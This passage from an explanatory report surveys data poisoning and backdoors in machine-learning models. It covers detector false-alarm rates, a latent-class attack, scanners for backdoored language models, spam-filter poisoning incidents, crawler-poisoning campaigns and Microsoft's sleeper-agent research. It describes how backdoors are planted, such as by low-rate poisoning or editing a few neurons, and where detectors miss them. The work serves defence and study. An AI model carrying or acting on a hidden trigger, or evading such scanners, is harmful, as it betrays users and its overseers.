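MMBD with the penalty did best overall, but its false-alarm rate rose to 14% and 12% on two other datasets. MMBD's detection rate was as low as 20% when a backdoor worked on only one source class. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because they come from only ten clean models per dataset.

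Even a 4% false-alarm rate is high for routine scanning. Researchers usually test detectors on collections with many backdoored models. In one set of language models described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, about half had a backdoor. If only one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, and a detector found 92% of backdoors with a 4% false-alarm rate, only about one in five of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

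### A class that nobody declared

Some attacks have features of both suppression and backdoors. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe an attack that uses a class the model has no label for. The attacker adds examples of this class to the training data under the label of a known class, and the model learns to treat them as part of that class. For instance, an access-control system might learn to accept a kind of intruder as staff. The errors occur on natural inputs without a trigger, as in suppression, but ordinary tests miss them, as with a backdoor, because a clean test set contains only the known classes.

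The researchers removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the list of answers and relabelled its training images as one of the remaining nine. They tested all 90 possible pairs of removed class and new label. On average, the models gave 93.4% of new images from the removed class the attacker's label. Clean accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for unpoisoned models. On ten classes of larger photographs, the attack succeeded on 77.2% of images, and clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.0% for unpoisoned models.

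An unpoisoned model would also have to assign the undeclared images to the nine classes it knows, none of which is correct. The shares assigned to those classes must add up to 100%, so the average share for a possible target class is 11.1%. The attack therefore had a large effect on average, though the effect may have been smaller for pairs such as cats and dogs, which models already confuse.

To detect the attack, Yang and colleagues start from random inputs and adjust them until the model confidently assigns them to a chosen known class, while penalising any resemblance between the inputs' internal features and those of every known class. In a clean model, the search should find nothing that meets both conditions. If the search succeeds, the model has probably learned something beyond the known classes and assigns it to the chosen class. The defender needs 30 clean images of each known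 class, but no training data and no examples of the undeclared class.

The detector's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the larger photographs. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 and 0.36, and MMBD scored 0.58 and 0.60, so these two methods, which were designed to find triggers, were of little use. The adjusted inputs sometimes resembled the hidden class, with cross shapes for aeroplanes and triangular sails for ships, which could help a person decide whether an alarm was genuine. Each dataset had only ten clean models, so the tests provide little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms in routine use.

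### Robustness against undetectability

A defender can defeat a backdoor by detecting it, or by repairing the model without knowing whether it is poisoned. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that earlier work underestimated defences by testing detection and repair separately. Using more poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, five poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked on 69% of triggered images, and the detector did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered images, and the AUROC rose to 0.80. The repair method was to train the poisoned model further on trusted images while pushing its internal features away from the old ones. Repairing a model poisoned with ten images lowered its clean accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for a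 model poisoned with 2,000.

Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair if clean accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. Within this limit, repairs using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data reduced the success rate of all six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less. ImageNet required 2.5%. They found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable, but an attacker who controlled the whole training process came closer to both. Backdoors in CLIP, a larger model trained on images and text, were easier to detect but harder to repair, and a full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

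Later work supports the claim that backdoors are harder to detect when less of the training data is poisoned. Yang and colleagues found that UNICORN detected one common attack 54% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with the 95% its developers had reported at a rate of 5%. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) found the same pattern with a different method. They train a small set of additional parameters towards each class in turn and measure how far those parameters move. They should move less for a class with a backdoor, because the model already supports a change in that direction. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the method's list of suspected classes included the real one in 96% of CIFAR-10 models. At 1%, it did so in only 42%. The list named about three of the ten classes, so it would include the right one about 31% of the time by chance.

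The trade-off may apply mainly to defenders who inspect finished models. Gao and colleagues examined training records instead and found 98.3% of poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.5% at 5%. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested only image models. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues installed in language models survived clean post-training, so a low poisoning rate does not always make a backdoor easy to remove.

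Some methods for removing backdoors have much greater drawbacks than others. Arazzi and Nocera compared five methods on models for which they had already identified the attacker's class. Each method used trusted data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over four image datasets.

| Removal method | Attack success remaining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 54.6% |
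| Neural attention distillation | 12.7% | 64.5% |
| Arazzi and Nocera | 19.9% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 32.2% | 76.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 32.6% | 72.6% |

The methods that removed most of the backdoor also damaged ordinary performance the most, so a removal rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy that remains. Neural attention distillation did much worse in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests. With the smallest set of trusted data, it left three of the six CIFAR-10 backdoors working on at least 95% of triggered images. Lukas and Kerschbaum allowed accuracy to fall by at most two points, which probably explains part of the difference.

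The trade-off is simpler for suppression. The damage to the chosen group is the evidence of the attack, so a more damaging attack is easier to detect when someone tests the model on that group.

### Scanning language models

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in language models because there are so many phrases to try. Kaneko's theorem is useful only to defenders who already have examples of triggers. In February 2026, Microsoft announced research meant to support a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*.

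The scanner uses the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it first tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training text and looks for fragments that recur. It then ranks these fragments as possible triggers by how they change the model's outputs and its attention (how it weighs different parts of its input). In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

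The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

The Microsoft scanner's first step may fail if the poisoned text rarely appears in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model with a backdoor that made it write obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. That passage stood out clearly when the researchers compared the model's internal features with those of another model, so generating text and then scoring it may work better than generating text alone. The test covered only one backdoor and one part of the scanner.

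Some defenders can only send prompts and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways of searching for triggers under this restriction in six language models. Feeding each answer back to the model as its next prompt uncovered triggers in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Neither method found any triggers in one of the six models. Feeding answers back also produced two false triggers in 1,185 attempts on clean models. This rate is low per attempt, but a scan may need hundreds of attempts, and both false triggers came from the same model.

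Recovered triggers can work without resembling the planted ones. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most recovered triggers were meaningless strings of characters, yet their average success rate at producing harmful answers was less than five percentage points below that of the planted triggers. Finding such a string shows that the model can produce harmful answers, but ordinary models may have similar weak points. To show that someone planted a backdoor, a defender would also have to run the same search on a comparable clean model.

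A defender who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this detects backdoors in small language models more easily than it identifies the trigger. The first version of the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a different learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Rescaling the parameter changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that set. For one family of models, the threshold depended on a single clean example, so the test's false-alarm rate for that family is largely unknown.

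Backdoor scanners look for a trigger or for the change that a backdoor leaves in the model's parameters. To detect poisoning that has stopped a language model from learning a topic, the defender has to know which topic to test, ask the model about it, and compare its answers with a trusted baseline.

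## Incidents, field reports and surveys of practitioners

In the detection tests, researchers had poisoned the models themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. Outside the laboratory, the longest record of poisoning attempts is for spam filters. These filters learn partly from messages that spammers write and, at large mail providers, from users' reports about those messages.

### Early attacks on spam filters

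A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then uses the counts for the words in a new message to estimate the probability that it is spam. In the early 2000s, people in the industry disagreed about whether spammers could "poison" such a filter by adding innocent words to their messages. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched the kind of filter they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, wrote that the tricks appeared very frequently in real spam but had little if any success.

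Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a Bayesian filter called POPFile at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also used a hidden remote image so that the sender could see which messages had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming found a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. This attack fails if the mail program does not load remote images.

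The 2004 demonstration mainly found words that the filter already treated as innocent. It did not depend on changing what the filter had learned, so it was not really data poisoning, despite the name. Graham-Cumming describes another 2004 experiment, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd did alter training data by adding common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The filter then treated more legitimate mail as spam, and its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

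Graham-Cumming's later test came closer to a suppression attack. The filter retrained itself on its own decisions, and a flood of junk messages diluted its evidence linking every typical spam word to spam. Recall for spam fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, while the filter made slightly fewer mistakes on legitimate mail. Clean accuracy over all 10,075 test messages fell by only about one percentage point, because spam made up a third of them. The attack needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 each. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, but either impractical or easy to defeat.

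### False "not spam" reports

Spammers gained an easier method when webmail providers began letting users vote on which messages were spam. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported that spammers were using bots to control large collections of compromised accounts, which sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam they received. According to the paper, these votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers' internet addresses could send it for longer.

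Google later saw the same thing on Gmail. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These four attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter are the clearest field evidence of suppression attacks. The attackers flipped labels to stop the filter recognising spam, or at least their own spam. They fairly clearly did this on purpose, since ordinary users have no reason to report spam as legitimate in bulk. But Bursztein does not report that any of the attempts changed which messages Gmail delivered. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who shifted one classifier would not necessarily have got more spam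 through.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. The other recommendation is to run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before launch, and to check that it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal content. These checks measure recall against a known baseline, so they should reveal poisoning that stops the classifier learning to detect any kind of spam in the curated set, but probably not a backdoor.

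Attackers also misuse feedback to make acceptable content look bad. Bursztein gives the example of users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. The campaign damaged the app's public rating, but whether it affected any trained model is unknown.

Two other accounts describe risks without reporting an attack. In an analysis on the site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky considers data poisoning far more dangerous to its own anti-spam model than specially written messages, because outsiders cannot interact with the model directly. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, warns that people could gradually shift a chatbot's behaviour by rating bad answers positively, if the developer trains on those ratings.

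### Near-identical ransomware samples

Antivirus companies share suspicious files through platforms such as VirusTotal, and some train classifiers on them. *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Someone had submitted many samples of that family within a short time.

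The samples were variants of a single file. They contained equivalent text strings, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable file. The researchers found that someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some variants would not run but were still labeled as part of the ransomware family.

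Unlike the 2006 worm-signature study, which simulated an outbreak, this case involved real files on a working platform, but it is still weak evidence of either attack. A classifier trained on broken variants might flag harmless files, which would reduce its precision, or it might give too much weight to features the variants shared, which could make it miss genuine ransomware that lacked them. AVID lists the case under poisoned data intake but gives no measurements of any model before and after the incident.

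The intent is also uncertain. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, another copy of the record, classifies the case as an incident and lists the actor as unknown. An attacker may have wanted to corrupt classifiers, but someone testing whether antivirus products could recognise rewritten malware might have left the same evidence.

### Public campaigns to spoil training data

Unlike spammers, campaigners against AI companies announce what they are doing. Artists have the most developed tool, Nightshade, which suppresses a concept in image generators. Its developers counted 250,000 downloads in the five days after its release in January 2024. The downloads show interest in the tool, but not how many altered images artists published or how many of those a company trained on.

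In 2025, website owners began to use traps against crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI training. A pseudonymous programmer released one called Nepenthes in January. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules through an endless series of generated pages, and can fill those pages with meaningless text. In March, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offered its customers a similar trap that wastes crawlers' time without poisoning the training data. Cloudflare filled its pages with accurate scientific facts because it did not want to add misinformation to the web.

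Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an attempt to trick technology companies' crawlers into collecting data that sabotages AI models, according to Futurism. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies. The claim rests on that source's word. If it is true, it matters for security, because an employee may be able to reach data that an outsider cannot.

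Supporters give different reasons. In an online discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, people quoted the project's statement of purpose, which opens by agreeing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about machine intelligence. One participant summed up the message as AI being a threat and poison a way to push back. Another saw the project more as copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay for it and poison to those that take it without paying. A third argued that even a temporary setback would allow time for other action against AI. A sceptic saw no way that the project would make the leading developers give up.

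TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. A campaign to make a model worse at everything can harm people who had no part in collecting the data. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may get a worse answer. False pages can also mislead human readers, even if no crawler finds them. A tool aimed at one concept is more selective in principle, though Nightshade's effect spread to related concepts in its developers' experiments.

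All of these campaigns aim at suppression or general degradation, and none needs a trigger. Their effect is much less clear than their intent. A few hundred documents can install a simple backdoor but would cause almost no general degradation, so making a large model noticeably worse requires getting far more text past the developer's filters.

News coverage can make poisoning look easier than it is. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page of invented claims about journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours. Developers do not normally train and release a new model within a day of a page appearing, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search. In that case their parameters never changed, and removing the page from the search results would stop them repeating the claims.

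### Microsoft's reports on coding agents

A company that fine-tunes a coding agent may download both the training examples and the starting model from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 12, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. The writers work in Microsoft's security research groups, including its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

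Microsoft classed the post as research, and its summary describes what such files can do without mentioning a victim or an attacker. This claim about feasibility is consistent with the experiments in which Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in command-line agents through pretraining data, but it does not show that criminals have used poisoned datasets against anyone's coding agent.

Two days earlier, Microsoft had published its own demonstration, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which describes how someone could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper agent", a model with dormant malicious behaviour, by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Installing this backdoor requires access to the model file and does not involve training data. Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents could detect such edits by looking for anomalies in the model's parameters.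 Poisoned training data changes parameters through ordinary learning, so this finding does not show that the same agents would recognise a backdoor that came from data.

An actual incident followed within days. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub, where many developers keep their code. The releases were on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and the program ran whenever Python started. The attackers "poisoned" the package by adding malicious code to it, and no model learned anything from that code.

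Microsoft had explained the difference between malicious code and a poisoned model in February, when it announced its backdoor scanner. The code carries out an attack itself, whereas the model has learned to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Security software can look for known malicious code in a package, but the learned behavior exists only as numbers among the model's billions of parameters.

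*AI Integrity* warns that attackers could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the legitimate one. It recommends that developers sign checkpoints and verify them at each stage. This can help against such swaps but, as with signed datasets, it detects only changes made after signing.

### What practitioners have reported

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, published the best-known early study of industry views. They interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems, and 25 said they did not have the right tools. When asked which attack would affect them most, more organisations named data poisoning than any other.

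Those answers measure worry and preparedness. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues later asked 139 industry practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks that concerned them. They also surveyed 271 practitioners to compare researchers' assumptions about attackers with how companies use AI. All the attacks they considered, including poisoning and backdoors, were applicable in practice, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information that would rarely be available. These surveys predate the spread of coding agents, so they provide little evidence of how often companies now fine-tune on strangers' data.

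Surveys, like incident reports, include only the attacks that respondents know about. An organisation that cannot detect backdoors would report none even if its models contained them. The 2020 interviews suggest that many organisations had no means of detecting them.

### Why known cases do not show how common each attack is

An attack enters the public record only if it has a visible effect and people notice that effect, trace it to poisoning, and publish the finding. The expected number of reports is the number of attacks multiplied by the probability of each step, given the ones before it. The table applies this calculation to 1,000 attacks of each kind, using invented probabilities.

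| Step | General degradation | One missing class | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack has a visible effect | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Someone notices | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Someone traces it to poisoning | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Someone publishes the finding | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reports from 1,000 attacks | 100 | 10 | 5 |

All three attacks are equally common in this example, but general degradation produces twenty times as many reports as backdoors. The real reporting probabilities are unknown, so nobody can correct the published counts for them.

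Developers are likely to notice general degradation because it lowers the scores they routinely check. Public misbehaviour is also easy to notice. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day, after users had led it to post abusive messages publicly. A missing class is easier to overlook, and even a developer who finds it may attribute it to scarce data or a difficult task. For Dahme's truck recordings, for example, the published figures are not enough to determine whether poisoning or the original data caused the errors.

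Most backdoors would have no visible effect until someone used them. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, notes that poisoned examples may also leave no obvious traces in the model. An attacker might plant a backdoor and never use it, or use it once in a way that looks like an ordinary mistake or break-in.

The way in which the known cases came to light supports this explanation.

| Case | Closest aim | Is intent established? | How it came to light |
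|---|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" votes, 2011 | Suppression | Yes, according to Ramachandran and colleagues | A study of votes from compromised accounts |
| "Not spam" reports on Gmail, 2017–2018 | Suppression | Yes, according to Google | Very large numbers of reports |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Unclear | No | A sudden rise in reports of one family |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | General degradation | Yes | The organisers announced it |

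In all of these cases, the evidence of poisoning came from the behaviour of the people or accounts supplying the data, or from the campaigners themselves. Someone who quietly contributed just enough documents for a simple backdoor would leave neither kind of evidence. Nobody discovered the poisoning in these cases through a drop in a model's recall or by reconstructing a trigger.

Some biases instead make poisoning look more common than it is. Incident lists can include attempts that had no effect, and journalists use "poisoned" for ordinary malware and for false web pages that a chatbot finds by searching. Companies that sell defences have a reason to stress the danger, as the makers of rival spam filters did.

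A better estimate would require examining models chosen at random. If a perfect detector found no backdoors in 300 such models, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of models had one. Real detectors are far from perfect. The best trigger-based detector that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a 4% false-alarm rate. At that rate, 300 clean models would produce about 12 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. A similar survey of suppression would need a trusted baseline and a list of classes or groups to test for every model.
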